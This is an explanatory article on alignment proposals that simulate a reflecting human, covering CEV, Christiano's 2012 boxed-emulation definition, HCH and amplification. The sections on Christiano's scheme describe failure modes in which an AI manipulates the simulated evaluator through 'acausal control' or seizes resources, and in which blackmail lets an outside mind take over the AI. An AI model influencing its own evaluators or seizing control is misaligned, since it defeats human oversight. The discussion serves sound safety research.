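# Simulated human reflectors as stand-ins for extrapolated volition

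## Extrapolated volition and the idea of simulating the person who reflects

A simulated human reflector is a stand-in for a real person whose considered conclusions define the goal of an artificial intelligence (AI). Software reproduces or predicts that person's thinking under conditions that favour reflection: plenty of time, good information and no pressure from others. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. It is a case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called indirect normativity, in which designers specify a process for working out the AI's values instead of listing them. The definition in the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

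The simulated reflector stands in for extrapolated volition, which is what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The term goes back to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a good deal about what such a wish would be but, by his own account, little about how to compute it. Schemes that simulate a reflector try to provide a way to do so.

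### Why not write the values down?

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a genie that enforces, throughout the universe and to the letter, whatever moral principles it is given. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told. If told to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each looping through the most pleasant experience available. If told to minimize human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy people's desires, it would find it easier to rewire them to want only to lie on the ground than to build a world that suits them as they are, partly because one person's preferences often contradict each other and no world could satisfy them all. Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that these are intuition pumps, but almost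 everyone recoils from the results, which is evidence that the requests left out some of what people value.

Yudkowsky expresses the same worry by writing what humans care about as a sum of components, U₁ + U₂ + U₃ and so on, one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. A programmer who manages to transfer rough versions of the first ten has still left out U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ (the numbers are only illustrative), and a powerful optimizer will freely sacrifice those. The programmer may also have the first ten wrong. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and sincerely tell it to arrange glorious deaths in battle, leaving their descendants to live with the result.

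Copying people's present preferences does not avoid this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people construct preferences from reasons and values, leave some pairs of options unranked, and change their minds with time and context. An AI matched to someone's preferences on one day captures only that day's preferences. Rather than extrapolating, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align many different AI systems with standards suited to each system's social role, which the people affected would negotiate. This alternative suits a world of many limited systems under continuing supervision. It offers less to someone who expects a single system powerful enough to determine the future, the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

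Reflection is attractive because a person who cannot state her values may still be able to say how she would look for them, such as by learning more, arguing with people she respects, and taking her time. If a machine could work out what she would conclude, she would not need to know the answer in advance.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by acting on the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. He describes CEV "in poetic terms" as the wish people would have under four conditions, and illustrates two of them with a man called Fred.

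Extrapolated volition is what we would wish for under four conditions. The first is that we "knew more". Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B. The second is that we "thought faster", which Yudkowsky stretches to cover thinking better. Someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana would prefer a simple one after another week's thought. The third, which has a larger effect, is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would look back in horror if his hatred faded, so his extrapolated volition does not include the killing. The fourth is that we "had grown up farther together". The procedure should model people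 among other people, not the person each would become by making decisions "alone in a padded cell".

Two further clauses apply the procedure to itself. Fred's view about which of his desires should count comes before the question of what those desires favour, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people would want that. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure meant mainly to find out what procedure humanity would prefer.

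The proposal calls extrapolated volition "coherent" because the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky offers some rough quantities for judging this. Spread is the degree to which a person's extrapolation is unpredictable. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with a man who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as on numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. Preventing something takes less agreement than steering everyone towards something, and future selves whose wishes would be hard to explain to people now have more power to veto than to command.

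Where people's wishes disagree, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a runaway machine, however far one extrapolates their wishes, but people may never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the deaths and let people order their own pizza. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop and call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. He accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent. He would allow a small search over rival definitions of "want", varying how far to extrapolate and choosing between two orders of evaluation. A human "Last Judge" would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no.

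Yudkowsky hopes that people's extrapolated volitions will agree because better information would remove factual disputes, better thinking would remove poor solutions, and hatreds between groups would cancel out while goodwill would add up. These mechanisms are plausible, but he acknowledges that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the remaining 20 per cent, and nothing in his procedure rules this out.

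The method used to combine people's wishes can itself cause harm. Bostrom proposed a parliament in which delegates for different views vote and trade. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in the version where a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1 per cent of delegates sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad for the others as their best outcome is good. The expected value of failed talks for the other 99 per cent is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than no future at all. They would concede almost everything to the 1 per cent to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to drop the random dictator as the starting point for negotiation. The Arbital page also calls CEV far too hard a target for anyone's first attempt at an advanced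 AI.

Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, trace the idea to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered identifying a man's good with what he would desire if he foresaw all the consequences of his choices. John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton later gave their own versions. The informed self is treated as an advisor because what it wants for itself can differ from what is good for the uninformed person. A woman who wants to see a film does well to look up the times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and has no wish to look them up. What matters is therefore what the informed version would want the uninformed one to do. Norlin (1995), reviewing Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, sums up the theory as the claim that "What is good for me?" means "What would my fully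 informed self have me pursue?" Rosati attacked that claim, arguing among other things that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that CEV has a less demanding task than these theories. Ideal-advisor theorists want to say what value is, so a single counterexample can refute them, whereas an extrapolation for an AI only has to find out what people value accurately enough to produce a good result.

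### From a wish to a procedure

None of this specifies what a programmer should compute. In Yudkowsky's description of the central step, the AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces a reading of Fred's volition. He adds that one could attach the same label to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

Simulating the person who reflects replaces the complicated notion of extrapolated volition with a procedure that a designer can state. In the simplest version, the designer fixes a starting state (a particular person at a particular moment), a setting for her to think in, a question for her to answer, and a rule for reading off her reply. Her reply becomes the AI's goal. An early form of this idea appears in Yudkowsky, who says that the result he wants to approximate resembles what would happen if someone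 inserted new knowledge into your mind, had you sit and think for a year, and watched what your opinion became after fifty years of growing up. Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) turned a similar idea into an exact definition, to his knowledge the first whose use would not obviously end terribly.

Specifying the person and her surroundings gives critics something definite to attack. They can ask whether this woman, in that room, with those books, would go mad, fall for a bad argument, or come to want things that would appal her today. But the result now depends heavily on her temperament and on chance events during her stay, whereas CEV was to draw on billions of people and their dealings with one another. A lone reflector in a sealed environment is uncomfortably close to the padded cell that Yudkowsky warned against, and a designer who wants her to have company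 has to include it in the simulation.

"Simulated" can mean different things, and the difference affects what can go wrong. One possibility is that a computer runs the person, usually imagined as whole brain emulation, in which software reproduces a particular brain's working closely enough to behave as that person would. A year of her thought then actually takes place, step by step, including any point at which her values change. The emulation may well be someone to whom the designers owe decent treatment.

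A computer may instead *predict* the person, as people do with their friends, producing what she would say without going through her thinking. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on the proposal, describes CEV as the AI's prediction of what idealized people would want. Prediction need not create anyone, but it can be wrong. Yudkowsky worried that a ban on conscious simulations would systematically bias the predictions, perhaps about what counts as a conscious simulation. He also thought that a population might be easier to predict than any one member. An AI could be 99 per cent sure that between 78 and 82 per cent of extrapolated humanity would accept some proposition while having little idea whether you would.

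The AI may instead only *reason about* a person, without anyone ever simulating that person or obtaining their answer. Christiano sets this out in *Indirect decision theory*, republished on Arbital. For each action *a*, let U′(*a*) be how good he would judge that action to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI does not know U′(*a*), so it uses its beliefs about U′ to pick the action with the highest expected value. Suppose it gives a 70 per cent chance that the reflector would rate a project at +10 and a 30 per cent chance that he would rate it at −100, with inaction at zero. The expected value is 7 − 30 = −23, so the AI does not start the project, even though the reflector would probably approve of it. Christiano thinks the imagined reflection need not be better than the AI at foreseeing an action's consequences, since consequences that the AI cannot anticipate could not guide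 its choice anyway.

That last arrangement makes sense only if one separates a specification from its approximation. The specification defines the target exactly, and it may be impossible to compute. Yudkowsky uses chess as an example in a comment under Muehlhauser and Williamson's article. A programmer can't implement an instruction to make "good moves", meaning wise and well-informed ones. But once there is a computable test for a won position, perfect play can be defined exactly as searching every line to the end. No machine can complete that search, but programmers then know what their shortcuts are meant to approximate.

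The same distinction separates two ways a simulated reflector can fail. The AI may guess badly about what she would say, and better modelling helps with that. But if the specification describes a woman who loses her mind in year forty, better modelling makes things worse, because the AI will then aim more precisely at the conclusions she reaches after losing her mind.

### Two questions about agreement

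Yudkowsky's critics have mostly asked whether different people would agree after reflection. A scheme that uses a particular person also raises the question of whether she would reach the same conclusions each time she reflected.

Suppose a laboratory scans the brain of a woman called Ines and starts two copies from the scan. One copy spends a year reading about animal minds, with a biologist for company. The other spends the year reading about the history of revolutions, mostly alone. Nobody lies to either copy, and neither makes a logical error. At the end of the year, the laboratory asks both how much of the future should go to creatures other than humans. The first says a great deal. The second has come to distrust anyone who answers such large questions, and would leave the decision to whoever is alive at the time. Both remember Ines's life before the scan as their own. Which copy has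 worked out what Ines would want?

Yudkowsky anticipated this. In his example, Fred begins as a hunter-gatherer and studies for years until he can write the code of a friendly AI. Yudkowsky thought that "different Everett branches of Fred", the Freds of parallel histories in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, would probably write different AIs. The philosopher David Sobel had made a related point against ideal advisors in 1994. A person's outlook changes over her life, so she has one idealized self for each moment, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Muehlhauser and Williamson call this the "too many voices" objection. They observe that picking one moment looks arbitrary, and that assuming all the selves agree needs a defence. Some philosophers go further and argue that idealization has no unique result.

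Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest simulating many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and seating some of them in a parliament. Yudkowsky liked this idea in his comment on the article, and wrote that there is no such thing as too many voices, only the number that the available hardware can model. Another commenter reasonably asked why a parliament should settle disputes inside one person when few people accept it as the final answer to disputes between persons. The outcome of a vote among copies of Ines would depend on who chose the years they lived through. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that if most of the possible years would drive her mad, a randomly selected parliament would be mostly mad.

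Copies of one person can agree with each other without agreeing with copies of someone else, and two people's copies can reach the same range of views without agreeing among themselves. If every copy of Ines reached one view and every copy of her neighbour reached the opposite one, the choice of person would decide the future, and the details of her year would hardly matter. If both sets of copies instead scattered equally widely over the same range of views, it would make little difference whom the laboratory scanned, but details such as which books were in the room would matter a great deal.

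CEV at least has a response to either sort of scatter, since the AI is supposed to estimate the spread and hold back where it is large. A scheme that takes its goal from a single run of one copy has no spread to estimate. If the laboratory had started only the first copy of Ines, the AI would now be setting aside a large part of the future for animals, and nothing in her answer would show that a different year would have changed it.

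## A boxed human with unlimited computing power: Christiano's 2012 definition

Paul Christiano's definition of April 2012 sets an AI's goal as whatever values an emulation of one person would eventually settle on in a single run, if placed in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing resources. He wrote most of it while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, and announced it on the web forum LessWrong in *formalizing value extrapolation*. Shortage of time was part of the motive, since people who feared a catastrophe could concentrate on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

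Christiano thought the result was only "not terrible". He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, and he told LessWrong's readers that they would not want to run an AI with these values. He did claim that it was precise, which would let people state their objections concretely and perhaps begin to answer them.

### From a recording to a utility

The definition has two parts, which Christiano labels H and T. H is a mathematical description of one particular human brain. T is an idealized computer with no limit on its memory or running time.

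To obtain H, the designers put a volunteer in a closed setting and record everything that reaches her as inputs x₁, x₂, … xₙ and everything she does in response as outputs y₁, y₂, … yₙ. H is the shortest program that, given the inputs up to any moment t, returns yₜ. The definition can refer to this program even though nobody could find it by working through all possible programs in order of length. The preference for short programs comes from the universal prior, which weights every computable hypothesis and halves the weight for each extra bit of program. Bostrom called the boxed model a "crypt", a name Christiano found unflattering, though he could not think of a better one.

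Length matters because many programs fit any finite record. A table of the volunteer's recorded answers fits perfectly but is useless for the next question. A program that works like a person is preferred to the table only once the table is longer than the program. If, for illustration, the program for a person takes 10¹⁵ bits and her typing conveys ten bits a second, the table would remain shorter for 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years. Measurements from inside the head supply information much faster, and the version that LessWrong's readers discussed used neuroimaging data, with H as the model that best explains them.

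Christiano later argued that a person is easier to specify because minds are delicate. A slightly garbled model of a brain makes bad predictions, so observations of the person soon rule it out. This is a good reply to the worry about selecting a slightly wrong model, but it does not rule out a program that matches all the recorded observations and then behaves differently from the person. Such a program could even be hostile.

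The next step connects H to T. The modelled person sits in a virtual environment with a terminal, types in programs and reads the results. Christiano needed to specify only the computer's input and output, and he thought a Turing machine with an input tape or a version of Python with unlimited memory would do. The person might start a program that never finishes, which would hang the terminal and keep the whole process from returning anything. A reader asked why she couldn't just stop the program. Christiano replied that the terminal could interrupt anything that runs for more than, say, a million years, which would catch ordinary mistakes. But he wanted her to be able to run arbitrarily long computations in the end, and no fixed cut-off allows that. Another commenter suggested adding an instruction to T that reports whether a given program will ever halt. No real computer can have such an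 instruction, but T is only part of a specification, so the drawback would be that the AI had something harder to reason about.

When the person has finished, however long that takes, she produces an output. That output is U, the quantity the AI tries to maximize.

### Why the output is a number

In Christiano's version, the person returns only a number, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. She does not write a description of a good world for the AI to bring about.

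An AI's conduct can affect the result of the computation, even though the computation is fixed, because the person has unlimited computing power and may use some of it to simulate possible worlds, including the one in which the AI is acting. She can see what the AI does there before settling on her number. Suppose the AI is choosing between curing a disease and seizing a power grid, and she would return 0.9 if she saw it cure the disease and 0.1 if she saw it seize the grid. The real AI and its simulated copy make the same calculation and therefore the same choice, so by choosing the cure, the AI makes her answer 0.9. This works only if such logical connections count as reasons to act under the AI's decision theory, as they do under updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai had proposed on LessWrong.

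With this arrangement, the designers don't have to decide in advance whether a utility function should be about states of the world, whole histories or something nobody has thought of yet. Wei Dai called it a nice answer to the question of what a utility function should be about. The people inside the computation also have fine control. Christiano pointed out that they could use the number to encourage the AI to replace itself thoroughly with a different sort of agent, and could watch the AI reasoning about them while they decided how to reward it.

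Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor to the forum, doubted that anyone could prepare a self-contained map of the world, or of human values, without making observations along the way. He also saw no reason why a single real number should be enough to express the comparisons that matter. Christiano's later *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, uses ratings of actions instead, though he left open whether maximizing an action's expected rating is a satisfactory substitute for maximizing the expected value of a world.

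A comment under *formalizing value extrapolation* describes the scheme as a trade. The AI has power over our world but cares only about the computation defined by H and T, while the people in that computation care about our world but have no direct power over it. If all goes well, the AI makes our world good and the people return a high number. The comparison shows how little the AI needs to care about anybody and how completely the outcome depends on the people in the computation.

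### Reasoning about a process that nobody runs

The plan does not require the computers in the definition to exist, because the AI only has to form beliefs about their output, and it can start doing so on weak hardware. This addresses the objection of a critic on LessWrong, who thought it superficial to hand a problem to an army of uploaded people on computers that do not exist. He compared the plan to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to the task. Christiano used torture as an example of what the AI could work out. People who read the definition can tell that the person inside would almost certainly give a low mark to an AI that tortured humans, and an AI that can carry out any reasoning that people can would know this too.

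The AI may run the program even though it doesn't need to. Another commenter pointed out that if reasoning leaves the AI too uncertain about the answer, it may decide to compute it and consume the universe's resources in the attempt.

Wei Dai argued that it is unsafe to assume an AI will infer from a formula whatever we can. In his example, the designers give the AI a cryptographic hash of the neuroimaging data instead of the data itself. The hash is a short string that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition of H now begins with a brute-force search for the data that produce this hash, and continues as before. If the hash is long enough, the search recovers the same data, so H and U are unchanged. We can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, because we know where the hash came from. An AI that cannot break the hash cannot infer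 this from the formal definition.

Christiano answered that the AI only needs to recognize that humans are good at predicting other humans, and then borrow their methods or ask them. He said it does not need to extract a model of a person from the definition. Wei Dai replied that borrowing the methods requires a usable model of a human, and he thought it implausible that an AI with roughly the computing power needed for an ordinary brain emulation would have one. He also did not see what the AI could usefully ask, since nobody knows how to formalize a word like "torture".

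This exchange looks different now that AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing and can discuss torture before anyone gives them a goal like U. That removes much of the difficulty of modeling people. The AI still has to connect what it knows about people to a formal object, the shortest program that fits certain data, and conclude that this program would behave like those people. Christiano had doubts about this step because he was unsure whether an AI with such a complicated goal would treat its environment as a draw from the universal prior. If it did, he thought it could probably work out where its utility function came from, but it might also conclude that it is living in a simulation and start worrying about the simulator's motives. He expected a properly formulated updateless decision theory to avoid both problems, but said the matter needed more thought. Years later he still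 listed whether an AI could reason about such an abstract definition as a basic concern, and credited Wei Dai with raising it at the time.

Another problem is that the AI starts with no understanding of human values and may become very powerful before it gains any. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Wei Dai classes Christiano's scheme as a "black box" design, in which the AI uses human minds to solve philosophical problems without its builders understanding what solving them involves. Such an AI seems to need superhuman power before it can get any answers from the black box. Its builders therefore cannot safely test the answers beforehand, and it is unclear why the AI would not cause a disaster in the meantime. A commenter on Christiano's original announcement had suggested that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world for the sake of U could probably also see that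 it should do so without causing great damage. The commenter was more worried that the AI would never manage to do anything at all.

Nesov replied that engineers could test the two parts separately. They could use simple programs they already understood to test an AI's ability to follow a goal given as a program. Once humans had developed brain emulation themselves, engineers could test the people in the box in the usual way. Requiring humans to develop emulation first is a large departure from Christiano's plan, in which the AI would have to reconstruct the person from data. Wei Dai objected that cruder AI modelled on the brain would probably arrive before faithful emulations, so a project that waited for emulations would come too late.

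### How clever must the person be?

An unintelligent person in the box would presumably fail, and one of the first comments on the announcement asked how anyone could be confident that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. Christiano's reply left that question open. He said that the AI had to be intelligent enough to understand roughly what was going on in the definition, and that this helps only if the process works for the reasons its designers believe it does.

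Unlimited computing power makes up for some lack of talent. Someone who can search every possible proof up to a billion symbols long doesn't need mathematical insight to learn whether a theorem has a proof of that length. But she can't use computing power to determine which theorems matter, or whether a program she has found that gives wonderful advice is a mind with plans of its own. She can try to make up for her own limits by creating cleverer helpers, but then she has to judge whether to trust them, with nobody to consult except the helpers. She therefore has to be cautious enough from her first day at the terminal, and this requirement matters more than any minimum level of intelligence.

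### Influence from the AI outside

The person's number depends on what she sees the AI do, and Wei Dai noticed that this gives the AI a way to influence her. If she simulates the AI, or reasons about it in enough detail, what she finds depends on what kind of agent it is. The AI can take this into account when it decides how to behave. It might behave so that she, on examining it, gives a definition that is easy to satisfy, rather than so that she judges the world to be good. Wei Dai called this "acausal control", since no signal passes between them and the AI affects her conclusion only because her thinking contains a copy of the AI's. On reflection, he judged it a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole, whatever sort of object the person is supposed to output.

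Nesov answered that the program should take no input, so that the AI cannot control it, and should output its result blindly. He called this a reverse "AI box" problem, because the people are in the box and must keep the AI out, whereas in the usual problem people try to keep an AI from talking its way out of confinement. Running a copy of the outer AI inside would be dangerous for the same reason as running any other unfriendly AI, so Nesov thought the objection added no new problem. Wei Dai granted that this was a good point.

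Christiano wanted to keep the AI out only temporarily. He wrote that the people inside let it in once they are powerful enough, because letting it in is how they control it. Nesov then argued that the AI is supposed to influence the final value of U, since that is what it means for the AI to have U as its goal, but must not influence the researchers while they are still working out how to define that value. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano saw this as a precaution that the people inside could relax once they understood enough theory to do so safely.

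Nesov's rule blocks messages, but it cannot stop a person with unlimited computing power from working out what the AI outside is like, and nobody outside can enforce a ban on trying. The ban is also hard to keep because she has to return a number rating the AI's conduct. To do that, she must examine the conduct or leave the rating to a program she has written, and she needs to settle her standards before doing either. If she only had to describe good outcomes, she could finish without ever examining the AI that would read her description.

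### The blackmail argument of 2013

In 2013 a LessWrong contributor announced a new argument against Christiano's proposal and reported that Christiano had agreed it was serious. The contributor declined to describe the argument, saying only that there was one obvious way to combine the proposal with "basilisks", ideas that supposedly endanger the people who think about them. The forum did not allow discussion of basilisks. The best known, Roko's basilisk, concerns a future AI that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to create it.

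The combination presumably arises because the person in the box has time and computing power to think about other powerful minds that exist somewhere, or might. She might work out that one of them would torture a great many people, perhaps copies of her, unless she sets her number the way it wants. If she gives in, the blackmailer would take control of the AI in our world without ever communicating with it.

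Christiano agreed that the indirect approach had this weakness, along with some related problems that did not involve basilisks. Yudkowsky, who did not think Christiano's approach was on the right track, suspected that the secret was either harmless or something he had thought of years earlier. He accepted that a remote attacker could use blackmail to take over an AI whose designers had not planned for it. But he thought AIs with directly specified goals were also vulnerable if they used a decision theory that accounts for logical connections or met opponents able to make credible commitments. The remedy would be a "no-blackmail equilibrium", a stable state in which making threats brings no benefit, and he said nobody yet knew how to describe one.

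Nesov doubted that blackmail differs in kind from ordinary bargaining. He thought the word mostly expresses how it feels to get a very unfair deal, and that the sensible policy is to avoid bargaining with strong opponents until one has learned to do it well. The people in the box could adopt this policy too. They can notice any problem that we can notice now, so only problems that nobody can solve are fatal to the definition. He was more concerned that the outer AI might have a faulty decision theory, lose a bargain of its own and abandon the goal it was supposed to work out.

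His answer works better for the version he favoured, with a prepared research team in the box, than for a single volunteer. The volunteer would have to adopt the policy before thinking much about the minds it protects her from, and then follow it for as long as she keeps thinking.

### What the person becomes

Christiano introduces his proposal with an informal example in which someone has a hundred years to think a question over. One commenter suggested that a man kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer, might grow resentful, fall mentally ill after the first ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulation started from a snapshot of his brain would feel the same way. The designers can't just cut out the parts of the brain responsible for boredom and resentment. If they provide entertainment,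 he may neglect the question or his values may change, and if the simulation ends as soon as he answers, he may think of little besides his approaching death.

Christiano replied that the person in the real proposal has far better conditions. With unlimited computing power, she would probably make herself an extremely pleasant place to work early on. She could also create a community to work with, made up of copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. This deals with Yudkowsky's worry about a padded cell, but it means she has to found a society as well as do philosophy. Critics replied that organizing these people, keeping them productive, and preventing both their values and her own from drifting would be far too hard for one person.

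Some of her tools would change her. If she builds her surroundings from nothing, small early choices affect all the later ones, so the process may be chaotic. One commenter compared the effect on her character to that of an untested psychedelic drug. A wish for attractive company could also lead to wireheading, the direct pursuit of pleasure without regard to anything else, and leave the question unanswered indefinitely. If she looked for colleagues by simulating every possible Earth to reconstruct people, she would also have to simulate worlds full of torment. One commenter thought no moral person would do this, so doing it would mean her standards had already changed.

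Christiano raised another source of drift. A person who finds herself at a computer of apparently infinite power will soon realize that she is in a hypothetical situation. He thought that this discovery would change his own views on the moral importance of hypothetical people. She might reasonably decide that people like her count for as much as people outside. In a related scenario, from a comment on *formalizing value extrapolation*, human values turn out to be largely selfish. The simulated people would eventually realize this, and could then direct the AI to look after them instead of us. Neither change requires madness or a mistake in logic, and the volunteer might have endorsed the first on the day of the recording if someone had put the argument to her.

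Nobody outside would know that any of this had happened. The AI is trying to maximize a number, and it treats a high number the same way whether it comes from a wise woman or from one who lost interest in our world a million subjective years earlier. The definition also doesn't compare one run with another, so nobody would find out that a slightly different first week would have produced a different society with a different standard of success.

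Christiano relied on the simulated person's ability to look after herself and on giving her enough time. In a later discussion he described his approach as letting reflection continue until one can expect it to have "converged adequately", meaning that further thought would no longer change much. He saw it as an advantage that this requires only predicting what will happen as she reflects, not a theory of how her mind is organized. But a person who has given herself over to pleasure has also converged, as has a society that no longer tolerates dissent. The designers would therefore need some reason beyond convergence to think that the result was good.

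Christiano later acknowledged, as a lesser concern, that hypothetical humans so unlike real people might reach bad conclusions, or at least different conclusions from ours. His later version relies on people who live in the real world under an AI's protection.

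## HCH: a person who consults copies of themselves

Christiano's 2012 definition relies on one person staying sane and well-meaning for as long as the reflection lasts. His next proposal instead divides the thinking among an enormous number of copies of the person, each of whom works briefly on one question, gives an answer and stops.

HCH is short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name Christiano chose after Yudkowsky proposed using a recursive acronym. Christiano defined it in January 2016, and LessWrong republished the definition as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In the definition, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano knew of no better way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though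 he said that HCH had plenty of problems.

### The recursion and its parameters

Write H(Q, M) for the answer that Hugh gives to a question Q when he can consult a machine M. HCH is then a machine that satisfies, for every question,

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH).

As Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on LessWrong, this describes a family of schemes, because somebody still has to choose the person and how long each copy has to think. A finite version also needs limits on the number of questions each copy may ask and the number of levels. At the bottom level a copy works alone, so HCH₁(Q) is Hugh's unaided answer. At each higher level, HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ₋₁). Each copy is paused while he waits for a reply, so the machine seems to him to answer at once.

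One early reader couldn't see how the recursion would ever end. If Hugh just hands his question to the machine, every copy does the same and nobody does any work. Another reader replied that this depends on Hugh's policy. Suppose he wants to prove a conjecture and sees that it would follow from lemmas A, B and C. He asks for a proof of each lemma separately. The copy who receives A sees that it would follow from simpler lemmas and asks for those, and so on until a copy can prove his lemma directly. The proofs then travel back up. The process is sure to finish if every copy asks only questions that are simpler, in some well-defined sense, than the one he received.

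Copies in different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times, because messages travel only up and down the tree. Strong HCH, a later variant, lets copies write to each other directly and use a shared memory. One copy could then write a textbook for a million others, but a mistake could spread to all of them just as easily. Christiano came to use "HCH" for the strong version, while most other people kept using it for the plain tree.

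Nobody can build an infinite tree of people, so Christiano also defined versions that engineers could train. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. For an algorithm A that learns from scores, max-HCHᴬ is what A produces when trained to maximize the score given by a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ. A third version replaces the algorithm with a betting market's forecasts.

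HCHᴾ is different from P's prediction of HCH. Engineers can compare HCHᴾ with what a real person says after consulting the current system, but they can't look up the infinite tree's answers. Similarly, Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* says that an AI that acted to please HCH itself would probably choose better actions than max-HCHᴬ, but nobody can supply HCH's scores to train it. No trainable version can be more capable than its underlying algorithm or market. Christiano guessed that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its algorithm and that the other two probably couldn't match theirs. He also expected that a more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

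Iterated amplification and distillation is the training method meant to approach HCH. It starts with a model that imitates one person's answers. In the amplification step, the person tackles harder questions with help from many copies of the model. In the distillation step, engineers train a new, faster model to reproduce the team's answers. The person then works with copies of the new model, and each round in effect adds a level to the tree. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) identifies HCH as the limit of this process when the training is pure imitation, and concludes that the result's safety depends heavily on who the humans are and what policy they follow.

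In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano and two colleagues tried the training loop on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. Because a hand-written program split up the questions in place of a person, the experiments tested whether a model can learn from its own amplified answers, but not whether people can split up the questions they care about.

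### A billion days of work

A reader of Christiano's post found it hard to form any intuition about HCH without limits, so he proposed some. Each copy has one day to think and may ask ten questions, and the tree has ten levels. He asked for the hardest problem that such a tree could solve.

The number of copies is 1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111. If each works for a day, together they do about three million years of work. Nine in ten are at the bottom, with nobody to consult. If every copy asks all ten questions at once, the whole tree finishes in ten days. If every copy waits for one answer before asking the next question, only one copy works at a time, and the tree takes about three million years to finish. Hard problems probably require a lot of waiting, since people often can't choose their second question until they have heard the answer to the first.

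Christiano guessed that this tree could do something roughly as hard as "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if messages could contain pointers, which let a copy pass on a reference to someone else's work without reading it all. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. His questioner, who was also less optimistic, wrote that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus and asked Christiano to describe a typical day at different levels of the tree.

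Some problems do suit the tree. Someone choosing where to live might be open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods and dozens of features worth checking. He can have one copy check housing prices in one neighbourhood and another check whether it is pleasant to walk in. Other copies combine the reports, and the copy at the top compares the finalists. This works because he knows the parts of the problem before he starts, whereas a Hugh who has never encountered calculus doesn't know the parts of general relativity. Even if the tree did discover the theory, the copy at the top would have one day to read ten answers and recognize it.

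More labour doesn't remove this difficulty. Defenders of the idea have estimated that someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in two billion years of reflection. Thirteen levels of copies would supply three billion years, but divided into about a trillion separate days. It is unclear whether these could achieve as much as consecutive days do for a person who remembers them.

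In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky argued that copies who each work for only a day might not be able to invent things that take longer to learn. His example was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that he thought nobody could explain by metaphor to a person who didn't know calculus. If each copy started the day knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by evening, he could not see how the copies would invent the method unless each one carried out steps it didn't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. As he understood the plan, it limited each person to a day because it relied on labelled examples of people at work, and nobody could collect enough of them if each person had to work for a month.

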